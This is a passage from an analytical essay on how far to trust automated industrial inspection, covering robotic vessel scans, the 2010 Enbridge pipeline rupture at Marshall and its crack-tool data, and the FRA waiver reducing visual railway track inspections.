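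Total and the Oil & Gas Technology Centre, a British research body, organised a better-timed comparison on the Elgin Franklin platform in the North Sea. Three companies scanned two pressure vessels from outside shortly before a shutdown in which inspectors would normally have opened them. According to Offshore Engineer's *Technology trials point toward shorter shut-downs*, the results correlated, and the scans therefore delivered the same outcomes as entry. Correlation alone does not establish this, because readings that were all wrong by the same amount would still correlate perfectly with the true thickness. Two vessels are also a small sample, and if both were in good condition, agreement would show little about whether the scans can find serious damage.

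### What persuaded owners, and what only attracted them

Brown asked how managers of plants worth billions of dollars came to accept robots. Wes Kirkland of the robot maker Inuktun answered that owners trust the sensor, which the robot merely carries to the right place. A probe can still detect thin steel when a crawler carries it, but an inspector who gets a poor signal can clean the spot, press harder or change the angle, while a crawler may just drive on.

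Tests with staged defects gave better evidence. Waukesha-Pearce Industries, an oilfield services company, wanted to send robots into fire tubes, tall chimneys on equipment that removes water from natural gas. Terry Nelson, a manager there, damaged a sound tube with drills and grinders. The robot found every defect, which convinced him. However, he had made the defects himself, and drilled holes are easier to recognise than natural cracks. Brown does not report how many defects there were or whether the person reading the images knew where to look. Blind tests for nuclear inspectors prevent such prior knowledge.

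A client of Avitas Systems, which analyses inspection data, gave the firm 30 years of maintenance records, held back the last five, and compared the firm's predictions with what had happened in those years. Avitas described its predictions as very accurate but gave no figure. The client then ran the system alongside its normal inspections for a year before deciding whether to adopt it. A parallel run tests the method on the owner's own equipment, including the dirt and awkward corners that a trial on a prepared sample represents least well. But the comparison will not reveal a defect that both people and machine miss, so the owner should investigate some areas that both have passed as sound.

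Keeping a person in charge also reassured owners. At Dow, a certified inspector plans each robot inspection and is responsible for the quality of the data, which Pigott considered no different from having the inspector in the process. This makes clear who is accountable for a mistake, but the inspector still sees only what the robot recorded.

The improved safety and lower cost would be just as attractive if the robots missed half of the defects. One company in Brown's account put the cost saving at up to two-thirds. An operator in Maslin's article paid about £215,000 for a typical inspection with entry and £25,000–40,000 for a scan from outside. Such savings lead owners to use a method more, and people can mistake wide use for proof that it works. Inspectors often use remote cameras to look for cracks in reactors, but the NRC found that the reliability of detection remained an unresolved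 issue "despite widespread use".

Safety is still a legitimate reason to use a less sensitive robot. An owner may decide that sparing people the risk of entry is worth some loss of detection, provided that the vessel can tolerate the loss or the owner inspects more often. The owner then relies on the robot while trusting it only modestly, and should record its lower detection rate so that later managers don't take its use as evidence that it performs well.

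The same operator in Maslin's article also began requiring engineers to justify opening a vessel, whereas before they had to justify leaving it closed. This organisational change would have raised the number of scans even if nobody's opinion of them had improved.

Inspection bodies have looked for evidence about the whole procedure. ESR Technology tested the HOIS process for remote internal inspection in table-top exercises and on a vessel retired from service. The American Bureau of Shipping accepted a special survey of four oil tanks on a floating production vessel in the Gulf of Mexico that robots completed without anyone entering, according to JPT's *Firm Completes First Fully Robotic FPSO Tank Inspection*. Regulators may instead certify a robot's safety. TankRob, an EU-funded crawler that inspects tanks while they are full, passed Europe's certification for equipment in explosive atmospheres,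 as CORDIS's *Robo-inspector checks industrial tanks from inside* reports. The certificate is good evidence that the crawler is safe to put in a fuel tank, but not that it finds corrosion.

### Covering more of the wall with a less sensitive method

Robots can often scan far more of a wall than an inspector has time to test by hand, but they may be worse at finding small flaws. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the type of damage. In a hypothetical example, a crawler scans 90% of a vessel's wall, including 90% of the welds. In the areas it scans, it finds 80% of deep pits but only 10% of fine cracks. An inspector tests only the welds, which make up 10% of the wall, and finds 90% of the pits and cracks there. If the pits are spread evenly over the wall but 90% of the cracks are at welds, the crawler finds 72% of all the pits and 9% of the cracks, while the inspector finds 9% of the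 pits and 81% of the cracks.

| Share of all flaws found | Crawler over most of the wall | Hand tests at the welds |
|---|---|---|
| Deep pits | 72% | 9% |
| Fine cracks | 9% | 81% |

Suppose one vessel in ten has a deep pit, one in ten has a fine crack, and the crawler makes no false calls. If it finds nothing, the chance of a deep pit falls from 10% to 3%, but the chance of a crack falls only to about 9%. An engineer with well-calibrated trust would give the clean result considerable weight for pits and almost none for cracks. The owner could use the crawler to inspect the wall and have someone test the welds with a more sensitive probe.

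The hand tests in the example don't include visual inspection. A person inside a clean vessel would see many deep pits, so a fair trial would count those too.

A coverage figure can also mislead when damage is concentrated where the robot can't reach. If half of the pits were behind a baffle in the unscanned 10% of the wall, the crawler would find 40% of them instead of 72%. A corrosion engineer can judge whether the missing areas matter if the report maps them, but not if it gives only "90% coverage".

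### From a thickness reading to the next inspection date

Engineers use the results to decide when to inspect again. The customary limit on the interval is half of the vessel's remaining life, calculated from its corrosion rate, or ten years, whichever is shorter, according to *Non-Intrusive Inspections and How to Accomplish Them with Automation*, a page by the robot company Gecko Robotics.

Suppose a wall was 20 mm thick when new and must not fall below 14 mm. After ten years, the thinnest reading is 18 mm. The wall has lost 0.2 mm a year and has 4 mm to spare, so it should last another 20 years, and the next inspection is due in ten. Now suppose the crawler missed a pit where only 16 mm remains. That spot has lost 0.4 mm a year and will reach the limit in five years, so the next inspection should be in two and a half years. Because of the missed pit, the vessel would run below its minimum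 thickness for the second half of the ten-year interval.

Changing from hand measurements to a robot can introduce another error. If an inspector correctly measured 18 mm five years ago and the wall is now 17 mm thick, the true corrosion rate is 0.2 mm a year, which leaves 15 years of life and an inspection interval of seven and a half years. If the crawler reads 17.5 mm, the apparent rate falls to 0.1 mm a year and the apparent life rises to 35 years, so the owner would wait the full ten years. Measuring some of the same points by hand at the first robotic inspection would reveal the offset.

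A robot with consistent readings can improve the estimate by returning to the same points each time, which makes changes easier to detect. Robots can also make inspections more frequent. Steve Trevino of the robot maker Diakont told Brown that owners usually wait 10 or 15 years before inspecting new tanks, and that a crawler that works in a full tank makes earlier checks affordable. As with the yearly inspections at Memphis, repeat visits add less if they miss the same places. A strip of floor under a fixed pipe, for example, would go unexamined every time.

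JPT, however, lists longer intervals between internal inspections among the benefits of BIKE's data. Extending the interval requires stronger evidence than deciding to use a robot, because a missed defect then has more time to grow. In the HOIS procedure, the team checks whether the work covered what the plan required before confirming or changing the vessel's risk-based inspection plan, which bases inspections on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do.

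### What owners and inspection rules accept

American Petroleum Institute guidelines let owners replace an internal inspection with an external one if it meets conditions that include coverage and data quality, according to Inspectioneering's *The Benefits of Non-Intrusive Inspection for Pressure Equipment* (2022), a notice for a robot company's webinar. ESR Technology's *Guidance notes for HOIS RP 103* (2020) likewise treats external scanning as a way to achieve the aims of an internal visual inspection. Conder's *Remote internal inspection of pressure vessels and tanks*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes both remote internal and non-intrusive inspection as viable alternatives to entry.

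SPRINT Robotics' *Now available* announced the industry's guidelines for robots inside empty vessels in 2020. They cover detecting and mapping metal loss and detecting other features. SPRINT still offered them in April 2026, together with a catalogue of 50 robotic technologies that it had confirmed as ready for use in the field. Being ready for use does not mean that a technology has a known probability of detecting pits or cracks, so an owner choosing from the catalogue still has to ask for test results on the damage expected in the vessel. According to Chevron's slides in TWI's 2024 presentation, the company's engineers qualify the technology, analyse the equipment and match the two, then use a robot selectively before using it more widely.

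Legal acceptance varies by country. Zeelenberg wrote that many governments regulate the inspection of equipment in service and would have to change their laws to specify how owners may use robots, as the Netherlands had begun to do. People also still enter vessels to make repairs. At a company studied by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, robots scan the vessels and produce reports, inspectors analyse the areas that may need repair, and workers go inside to repair them by hand.

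## A ruptured oil pipeline: inspection data that was trusted too far

A refinery owner can send someone into an empty vessel to check what a robot reported, but the operator of a buried oil pipeline can't, because the pipe is narrow, runs for hundreds of miles and lies under several feet of soil. Operators rely instead on in-line inspection, in which the oil carries an instrument through the pipe while its sensors record the condition of the wall. An operator who misreads that record may not find out until the pipe leaks.

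### A tool that travels with the oil

Pipeline crews call the inspection tool a pig. One crew loads it into the line, the oil pushes it along, and another crew takes it out downstream. A wheel on the tool measures distance, so analysts can tell where it took each reading.

Details of these tools and their limits became public after a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), Enbridge had used three types of tool on the line since 2004:

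- an ultrasonic wall-measurement tool, which finds metal lost to corrosion
- a magnetic tool, which magnetises the steel and detects the field that leaks out where metal is missing
- an ultrasonic crack tool, which uses echoes to find and size cracks that run along the pipe

These tools are robots only in a limited sense. They record the pipe without an operator, but they can't steer or stop to re-examine a spot. Data collection is highly automated, but people decide what to do about the findings.

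After a run, the inspection firm's software estimates the size of each feature and an analyst decides what type it is. The pipeline operator's engineers then calculate the pressure at which the pipe would fail at each feature and choose which ones to dig up. The crack tool on Enbridge's line could detect cracks more than 30 mm long and 1 mm deep, with a stated depth tolerance of ±0.5 mm.

### The rupture at Marshall

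Enbridge's Line 6B carried crude oil from Indiana through Michigan to Ontario. The company installed it in 1969 and wrapped the steel in polyethylene tape. On the section that failed, the tape had come loose around the lengthwise weld. Moisture collected under the tape, which also blocked the electric current meant to protect the steel from corrosion. Small cracks grew from the corroded surface and joined.

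On 25 July 2010, during a planned shutdown, the pipe split along a length of about 2 metres. The highest pressure recorded just before the rupture was 486 pounds per square inch (psi), well below the permitted maximum of 624. The crack had already gone through 5.4 mm of the 6.5 mm wall at its deepest point.

About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped into wetlands, a creek and the Kalamazoo River. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB published its findings.

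### What the 2005 inspection recorded

The inspection firm PII Pipeline Solutions had run the crack-detection tool through Line 6B in 2005, five years before the rupture, and reported six cracks on the 12-metre section that later failed. One was 51.6 inches (1.3 metres) long and lay exactly where the pipe would split. PII estimated its depth at 12.5% to 25% of the wall thickness.

PII used two labels for cracks, and Enbridge had a different rule for each. Enbridge dug up a "crack-field" feature, a cluster of small cracks, if its longest crack measured at least 2.5 inches or if the feature's depth was 25% to 40% of the wall thickness. It dug up a "crack-like" feature, a single crack, only if the crack was deeper than 40% of the wall thickness or if the calculated failure pressure was below 796 psi, the pressure the builders had used to test the pipe with water.

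A junior analyst at PII labelled all six features as crack fields, but a supervisor changed the labels to crack-like during a final quality check. PII re-examined the data after the rupture and concluded that the junior analyst had been right. The longest crack within the 51.6-inch feature measured 3.5 inches, so under the crack-field rule Enbridge would probably have dug up that section of pipe in 2005.

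The label also affected the estimated depth. PII's 2005 software treated the feature as a single crack and estimated its depth at 1.6 mm. Software that PII developed in 2008 for crack fields estimated 2.3 mm from the same inspection.

### The calculation with and without error

The wrong label would have mattered less if Enbridge had calculated the pipe's strength cautiously. Its engineers estimated a failure pressure between 796 and 867 psi for the 51.6-inch feature, just high enough to avoid a dig. Three choices made the pipe look stronger than it was.

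The first concerned wall thickness. Enbridge used 7.2 mm, a figure from the crack tool, although the pipe's nominal thickness was 6.35 mm. PII had the tool measure thickness only to help size the cracks, and did not intend the result as an accurate local value. The NTSB calculated that this choice alone added 14% to the estimated pressure the pipe could bear.

Enbridge also made no allowance for the tool's 0.5 mm tolerance. It used the top of the reported depth range, 25% of the wall thickness or 1.8 mm, but this was only 0.2 mm more than the software's own estimate.

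Finally, Enbridge ignored corrosion when it assessed crack depth. The crack tool measured depth from the corroded surface, so engineers had to add the depth of the corrosion to find how far the damage extended into the wall. In 2004, the wall-measurement tool had found corrosion up to 2.2 mm deep at this spot.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much these choices mattered. For a crack this long, the failure pressure is very roughly proportional to the thickness of sound metal left behind it. The calculation starts from 867 psi, the highest result Enbridge could have obtained, to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

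| Assumptions | Metal left | Failure pressure, at most | Dig required (below 796 psi)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enbridge's in 2005 | 5.4 mm | 867 psi | No |
| Tool tolerance added | 4.9 mm | about 785 psi | Yes |
| Nominal wall thickness | 4.5 mm | about 725 psi | Yes |
| Corrosion added | 3.2 mm | about 515 psi | Yes |
| All three changes | 1.8 mm | about 290 psi | Yes |

The pressures in the table are only an outline, and Enbridge's software was more elaborate. But the NTSB reran the assessment with that software and also found that any one of the three changes would have put the feature on the list for excavation.

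The last row is certainly too pessimistic, because the pipe went on working at up to about 530 psi for years after the inspection. The laboratory later found only 0.8 mm of corrosion at the deepest part of the crack, much less than the 2.2 mm maximum from 2004. Adding up every worst case can therefore exaggerate the danger. Here, that would have led Enbridge to make at most one unnecessary dig, whereas by relying on the optimistic figures it left a growing crack in the ground.

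Enbridge also set a lower safety margin for cracks than for corrosion. It dug up corroded spots if their calculated failure pressure was below 867 psi, but dug up cracks only if it was below 796 psi, even though it considered crack tools less reliable than corrosion tools. Of 929 crack-like features on the line, 29 fell below the crack limit and 61 below the corrosion limit. Applying the corrosion limit to cracks would have meant about 32 more digs, including one at Marshall.

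Enbridge then had to decide how long to wait before the next inspection. Its model assumed ordinary metal fatigue, in which pressure changes slowly extend a crack, but cracks in a corrosive environment can grow ten times as fast or more. The model gave an interval longer than the five years federal rules allowed, so Enbridge kept to five years. It was carrying out the next crack inspection of Line 6B when the pipe ruptured.

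### Where the trust was misplaced

The sensor deserved most of the trust that Enbridge placed in it. It passed through the section and recorded the crack, though it understated depth on corroded steel, and PII admitted that it had never explicitly told Enbridge about this weakness. But Enbridge already instructed its field crews to add wall loss to crack depth. It had no matching procedure for the engineers who assessed the inspection data.

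Enbridge's trust in PII's label was harder to justify. Analysts sometimes mislabel features, and at Enbridge a label could determine whether anyone examined the steel. A more cautious operator would have applied the stricter rule whenever the label was in doubt. But it would have needed PII to report that doubt, and the final report showed only the supervisor's label.

The calculation then turned an uncertain depth into a single pressure, which was used to decide whether to dig. At each step, the next person received less information about how wrong the figure might be. A feature that passed by a few psi was in the same category as one that passed by hundreds.

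Enbridge's procedure for doubtful cases made this worse. If a crack's first calculated pressure was too low, Enbridge asked PII for a refined depth and calculated again. The deepest of the six features, a 9.3-inch-long crack elsewhere on the section, passed on the second attempt, although PII says it does not stand behind the accuracy of refined depths. Rechecking only the cracks that fail will clear some false alarms, but it cannot catch a dangerous crack that passed the first check.

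Bertovic's trainees, who read scans with an unreliable aid, could each have caught more errors by trusting it less. At Enbridge, overtrust was part of the written procedure, so an engineer who doubted the tool but followed the rules would still have left the cracked pipe in the ground. A questionnaire about trust might not have revealed this problem, and training people to be more sceptical would not have solved it.

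The company also had reasons to change the procedure before 2010. In 2002 its Line 4 ruptured near Cohasset, Minnesota, at a crack that inspections in 1995 and 1996 had not identified. In 2007 Line 3 ruptured at a crack near Glenavon, Saskatchewan. An inspection with the crack tool a year earlier had put the crack's depth at 12.5–25%, but investigators found it had reached 40%. Enbridge responded by including tool tolerance in its calculations for Line 3, but never reran the 2005 data from Line 6B.

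A third warning came in January 2010, when Line 2 ruptured in North Dakota. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US pipeline regulator, found that the crack tool had picked up the defect five months earlier but the inspection firm had left it out of its report. To learn from such failures, an organisation has to revisit the decisions it made when it trusted the tool more.

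### What the NTSB said of the organisation

The NTSB found that "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge made the rupture and the long release possible. The company had dealt with the immediate causes of earlier accidents without looking for a pattern. The groups that managed cracks and corrosion worked separately, and no clear procedure required them to share data. As a result, nobody was responsible for overlaying the 2004 corrosion map on the 2005 crack map, which would have shown both kinds of damage in the same place.

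NTSB chairman Deborah Hersman spoke of "a complete breakdown of safety at Enbridge" at the meeting where the agency presented its findings (Inside Climate News, *Federal Agency Blames ‘Complete Breakdown of Safety at Enbridge’*, 2012).

The regulator was also at fault. PHMSA had noticed in 2006 that Enbridge's inspection groups operated "semi-independently", but it did not check whether the company fixed this. Federal rules specified how to calculate the remaining strength of corroded pipe but gave no method for cracked pipe. A PHMSA official told the NTSB that the agency expected operators to dig up every crack, but the rules did not clearly require this, and Enbridge had not been doing it.

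The company had relied too heavily on its inspection data, but it also put too little trust in its leak alarms. Alarms went off in the Edmonton control room as soon as the pipe split. The staff attributed them to column separation, a bubble of vapour in the line that can set off the same alarms. They restarted the pipeline twice, and 81% of the oil that escaped was pumped during those restarts. They recognised the rupture only after 17 hours, when a gas company worker rang to report oil on the ground.

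The staff had some reason to doubt the alarms, since column separation often caused alarms when they started or stopped a pipeline. But alarms on Line 6B were rare, the land around Marshall was too flat for column separation to be likely, and the pressure there stayed at zero when the pumps ran. Low trust in the alarms may have been reasonable on average, but the evidence did not support it on this line that night.

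### How digs test a tool

Pipeline operators can check an inspection tool by digging. A crew exposes the pipe, strips the coating and measures the reported crack with a hand-held ultrasonic probe or by grinding the steel away until the crack disappears. Engineers then compare the measured length and depth with the tool's figures. They can also recalculate the failure pressure from the field measurements. The consent decree, a court-approved settlement between the US government and Enbridge over the spill, calls the result the "Field Burst Pressure" (US Environmental Protection Agency, 2017).

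Suppose an inspection firm claims that 80% of its depth estimates are within 0.5 mm of the truth, and the operator digs up 20 cracks to check. If only 11 estimates are that close, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a tool that met it would do that badly only about 1% of the time. If 16 are that close, the result matches the claim, but 20 digs are too few to confirm it, because the true figure could still be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

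The operator should also check the direction of the errors, since a tool could report every crack 0.4 mm too shallow and still be within its tolerance.

An error that Enbridge considered acceptable could reverse its decision about whether to dig. Before the Glenavon rupture, the company counted inspection data as accurate enough if it was within 10% of the field results. The 51.6-inch crack at Marshall would have required a dig if even the highest possible result, 867 psi, had been just over 8% lower.

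Digging up only the cracks that a tool reports as deep can distort a test of its accuracy. In an invented example, a pipeline has 100 cracks that are 2 mm deep and 100 that are 3 mm deep. The tool reports half of each group as 1 mm too deep and the other half as 1 mm too shallow. The operator digs up every crack with a reported depth of 3 mm or more. It finds 50 cracks that are 2 mm deep but were reported as 3 mm, and 50 that are 3 mm deep but were reported as 4 mm. All 100 are shallower than reported, so the operator concludes that the tool always errs on the safe side. But 50 of the 3 mm cracks remain in the ground because the tool reported them as 2 mm.

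To avoid this, an operator would have to dig up a random sample of the features that look harmless. Crews should also examine all the pipe they expose, because cracks the tool did not report are the only direct evidence of its probability of detection. These digs are hard to justify to a manager who wants each one to end in a repair, but without them the operator learns only about the tool's false alarms and overestimates.

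### What Enbridge and the regulator changed

Enbridge changed its crack assessments after the accident. It now uses the smaller of the nominal and measured wall thicknesses, adds a tool error estimated from digs, and compares the maps of corrosion and cracks. It also committed to enough digs to draw statistical conclusions about each tool. The NTSB welcomed some of these changes but objected that the company's crack growth model still did not account for faster growth in corrosive conditions. Enbridge also announced that it would replace the whole US part of Line 6B.

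In its 2014 bulletin *Lessons Learned From the Release at Marshall, Michigan*, the regulator, PHMSA, asked all operators to check their own programmes for the same faults. The bulletin was only advice, but the settlement with Enbridge bound the company to detailed requirements, with separate sections on reviewing inspection data, predicting burst pressure, choosing where to dig and setting the time until the next inspection (EPA, 2016).

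PHMSA's *Safety of Hazardous Liquid Pipelines* (2018) extended inspection requirements to oil pipelines outside the populated or sensitive areas that earlier rules covered. Operators must assess these lines at least every ten years if they can take an in-line tool. That requirement would have made no difference at Marshall, where Enbridge had already inspected the pipe and misjudged the result. PHMSA's *Safety of Gas Transmission Pipelines* (2022) revised repair criteria, but only for gas pipelines.

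The EPA later alleged that Enbridge had failed to evaluate thousands of shallow dents in time, and in effect told the company that it should have dug more, according to the Star Tribune's *EPA fines Enbridge $6.7 million for response to pipeline-safety issues*. Enbridge called the violations largely administrative and said the pipelines involved never had any safety issues. Both sides could be right about the dents, since most shallow dents may be harmless, but an operator has little evidence that a particular dent is harmless if it hasn't evaluated it.

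### How accurate crack tools are now

The 0.5 mm tolerance applies to a tool from 2005, and today's tools may be more or less accurate. When Enbridge inspected Line 6B again in 2011, PII reported 4,478 cracks and similar features, compared with 7,257 in 2005. Because cracks do not heal, much of the drop probably came from a change PII made in 2008 to how it identified features. An operator therefore can't assume that digs from before such a change show how accurate the new results are.

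In a later settlement, Enbridge agreed to work with an inspection firm on a tool that would detect and size cracks better, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Fined for Failing to Fully Inspect Pipelines After Kalamazoo Oil Spill*. This suggests that neither the company nor the government was satisfied with the existing tools.

Cracks that run around the pipe instead of along it were still hard to assess in 2024. According to a change to the consent decree that the Department of Justice (2024) filed that June, a tool used on one Enbridge line in 2019 often misidentified features at the welds between pipe sections as such cracks and could not determine their depth. The filing also states that no tool could assess these cracks in another line, whose diameter varies from 36 to 48 inches. This account may reflect the position of Enbridge, which had an interest in showing that the inspections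 were impractical.

There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how accurately crack tools measure depth. The best evidence would come from digs, but operators and inspection firms mostly keep the results private. An engineer who receives a crack report therefore has good reason to ask for the dig results behind the stated tolerance, from pipe with similar coating, corrosion and welds.

Even an accurate crack-detection tool might not find hard spots, which are patches of unusually hard steel left by manufacturing. PHMSA (2024) warned operators that hard spots may affect more pre-1970 pipelines than engineers had thought.

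## Railway track: the dispute over replacing visual inspections

A pipeline operator has to dig to check what an inspection tool reported, but a railway can send someone to look at the track. US rules require these visual inspections, twice a week on most busy lines. The largest freight railways want to send inspectors out less often because sensors on ordinary trains now measure the track. The track workers' union opposes this, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, has had to decide how far the evidence justifies the change.

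### What a train measures and what an inspector sees

A track geometry system measures the rails' gauge (the distance between them), cross-level (the difference in their height), warp (how quickly that difference changes along the track), alignment (how far they stray sideways) and profile (dips and humps). Crews traditionally ran these instruments on special vehicles. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a report to Congress, describes unattended versions that ride on a car or locomotive in an ordinary train and measure all the track it covers. They also measure the track under a train's weight, which matters because rails that spread or sink only under load can look sound to a person beside an empty track.

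An inspector walks the line or rides along it in a road vehicle with rail wheels, looking for decayed ties, missing fastenings, loose joints, bad drainage and damaged switches. They may also come across sudden hazards, such as a washout or an obstruction. Neither the inspector nor the geometry system can detect cracks inside a rail, so the rules require a separate automated test for them.

The FRA told Congress in 2023 that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect in its track rules, so visual inspections were still necessary. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the railways' trade body, concedes in *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* that people are better at judging vegetation, turnouts and frogs (the parts of a switch where one rail crosses another). But it argues that defects in ties, spikes and ballast, the crushed stone under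 the track, typically show up as geometry defects too.

This argument also weakens the AAR's claim that automated inspection finds defects earlier. A decayed tie changes the gauge only once it lets the rail move, and an inspector may notice the decay before then. Low trust in a geometry system's ability to find decayed ties or missing spikes in time is therefore well calibrated. Low trust in its gauge readings would need separate evidence, because even the FRA, which long resisted the railways' requests, accepts that these systems detect small changes in geometry quickly and accurately.

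### From test programmes to a national waiver

The visual inspection requirements date from 1971, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. Inspectors must check most busy track by eye twice a week, but only once a week on slower lines that carry no passengers and less than 10 million gross tons a year. Railways may use geometry systems as often as they like, and need the FRA's permission only to inspect by eye less often.

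In 2018 the FRA began approving test programmes in which six large railways would measure track geometry more often and reduce visual inspections in phases. The programmes ran for 18 to 32 months, and the last ended in November 2022. BNSF's programme led to a 2021 waiver that let the railway continue with fewer visual inspections on two busy routes. CSX never went below two visual inspections a week.

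The FRA refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver in 2022. ITIF (2022), a technology think tank, blamed the refusal on outdated rules and pressure from organised labour. An advisory group reviewed the test results over 11 meetings but could not agree, and ended its work in March 2024. In a proposed rule that October, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) accepted the safety benefits of geometry systems but said they were not a substitute for visual inspection.

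The AAR asked for an industry-wide waiver in April 2025. *TGMS Waiver Petition*, by its lawyer Gordon (2025), proposed two visual inspections a month. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted a narrower waiver on 5 December, after 34 public comments. In the table, a severe defect is one so far outside the limits that the railway would have to lower the track's speed class by at least two steps.

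| | Ordinary rules | AAR's request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection, busy track | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Travel over each main track | Every two weeks | Monthly | Every two weeks |
| Geometry measurement | Not generally required | Monthly | Monthly |
| Geometry defects allowed per 100 miles | No limit | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Severe geometry defects allowed per 100 miles | No limit | 0.2 | 0.1 |
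| If a railway exceeds a limit | Not applicable | Ordinary rules after two months | Ordinary rules from the next inspection week |

The other main dispute was over repair times. The AAR wanted up to 72 hours after a measurement to verify a defect or start dealing with it, or 48 hours for a severe one. Larsen and Titus (2025), two House Democrats, objected that existing rules require immediate action. The Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025) warned that trains with passengers or hazardous materials could run over a known defect for three days. The FRA said nobody had given it a reason to allow that much time. It required railways to protect trains from severe defects as soon as they are notified, and from other geometry defects within 24 hours.

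However, the FRA's time limit starts only when a qualified person has validated the data, whereas the AAR's would have started at the measurement. If validation took three days, a railway could act four days after the measurement and still meet the 24-hour limit. The FRA requires prompt validation but sets no deadline for it.

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF followed on its southern territory on 5 April. CSX planned to start on 1 July, and BNSF planned to start on its northern territory on 5 July. The track workers' union, BMWED, estimated that the waiver would then cover nearly a third of the track of the largest US railways. The waiver took effect on Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 2 August, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026).

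At the end of October 2026, the December 2025 decision was still in force. After the first year, the FRA plans to review the results before it considers any further cut in visual inspections. The waiver expires in December 2030 unless the FRA extends it, and the agency can pause or withdraw it earlier.

### What a fall in geometry defects shows

The railways' main evidence is a fall in geometry defects. According to Gordon, defects per 100 miles fell 92%, from 3.08 to 0.24, on the track in the test programmes and waivers. The industry average beforehand was 5.91. BNSF reported a 63% fall on its line between Los Angeles and Chicago, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*.

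These figures are good evidence that measuring track often and repairing the problems found reduces geometry defects. They are much weaker evidence that railways can safely inspect by eye less often, because some railways began measuring more often at the same time as they reduced visual inspections, and others did not reduce visual inspections at all. In its decision, the Federal Railroad Administration wrote that data from a railway that keeps its visual inspections cannot show that reducing them is safe.

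The figures also omit defects that the system does not measure. Suppose a line has 3 geometry defects and 30 loose joints or missing fastenings per 100 miles. Monthly measurement cuts the geometry defects to 0.3, but halving inspectors' visits causes the other defects to rise to 40. The railway would correctly report a 90% fall in geometry defects, although total defects had risen by 22%.

Even among geometry defects, the overall rate can fall while the safety-critical rate does not. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) reports that its own measuring vehicles recorded 5.1 readings outside the limits per 100 miles in 2022 and 4.5 in the first 11 months of 2024, a fall of 12%. Safety-critical readings stayed at about 1.2 per 100 miles.

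The benefit of frequent visual inspections depends on how fast defects grow. Gordon argues that two inspections a month are enough because the defects that geometry systems miss develop slowly, but gives no growth rates. If each inspection has a 50% chance of finding a defect that becomes dangerous after two weeks, the chance of not finding it in time is 6% with two inspections a week, 25% with one a week, and about 50% with two a month. If the defect instead takes eight weeks to become dangerous, the chance falls to 0.4% with weekly inspections and about 8% with two a month.

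The FRA's choice of weekly inspections is therefore easy to defend for defects that develop slowly and harder for those that develop quickly. A washout can develop in hours, so neither schedule offers much protection against it, and railways rely on special inspections in bad weather. The Long Island Rail Road has the longest experience with weekly inspections, which it has combined with quarterly geometry measurements under a waiver since the 1970s. But it is a commuter railway, and the FRA treats such railways separately because their equipment and operations differ so much from those of freight railways.

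The waiver's defect limits have weaknesses too, because each railway proposes how to group its lines and the FRA applies the limits to each group's average. BNSF's 23,933 track miles form only two territories. A territory of about 12,000 miles could have 240 geometry defects, 12 of them severe, all on a few bad lines, and still qualify. Union Pacific divided 2,198 miles into ten groups, so a single severe defect would put an average-sized group over the limit for severe defects. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) cites three Union Pacific routes breaking this limit in the first month as a warning sign, but as few as three defects may have caused this.

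The union's objection to large groups is sound, however. The FRA partly addresses it by requiring railways to report where each defect is, so anyone with the monthly reports can look for clusters.

Because the limits are looser at lower speeds, a railway could also improve its figures by ordering trains to slow down before a measuring run and lifting the order afterwards without repairing anything. The FRA prohibits this.

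### Two hundred to one, or one to eight

An Association of American Railroads fact sheet (2025) states that automated inspection identified 200 times more defects than visual inspection in one test. Gordon's petition traces the ratio to a 2023 appeals court opinion in a case between BNSF and the FRA. The opinion attributed the ratio to the FRA's own findings. The petition does not give the counts behind the ratio. The union counters that in the first month of the waiver, people found 3,573 defects and machines found 454, or about one for every eight that people found.

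The union's website gives more detail but different totals. For the first month, it lists 2,560 defects found by people on BNSF's southern territory and about 610 on Union Pacific, a total of about 3,170, compared with 247 found by machine. The table shows these counts and those from the railways' earlier submissions.

| | Found by people | Of these, geometry defects | Found by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
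| BNSF, before the waiver | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, before the waiver | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | not given | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | about 610 | not given | 90 |

Most of the defects that people found were of kinds the machines don't look for. If everything the machines reported was a geometry defect, they found 4.6 times as many of these as people did on BNSF and 2.2 times as many on Union Pacific. Using the total of 3,573 to argue that the machines perform badly therefore reflects mistrust of their geometry readings. It is overtrust to argue from the 200-to-1 ratio that people can inspect less often, because this credits the machines with finding defects they can't detect. Even for geometry defects, these counts don't support a ratio near 200 to 1.

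One comparison does raise doubt about how well the machines detect geometry defects. Before the waiver, BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 severe geometry defects, while its machines found only 10. The inspectors may have visited track that the machines had not measured, or the machines may have missed severe defects. Until BNSF explains the difference, limited trust in its automated inspections is reasonable, at least as evidence that a whole territory is free of severe defects. The union's letter to Congress omits this comparison and uses the much weaker comparison of totals.

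To argue against the railways, the union also cites defects that inspectors found on track the machines had already measured. A broken fastening shows only that the machines and inspectors check for different things. A geometry defect would be stronger evidence against the machines, but it could have appeared after the measurement. The published totals do not separate these cases.

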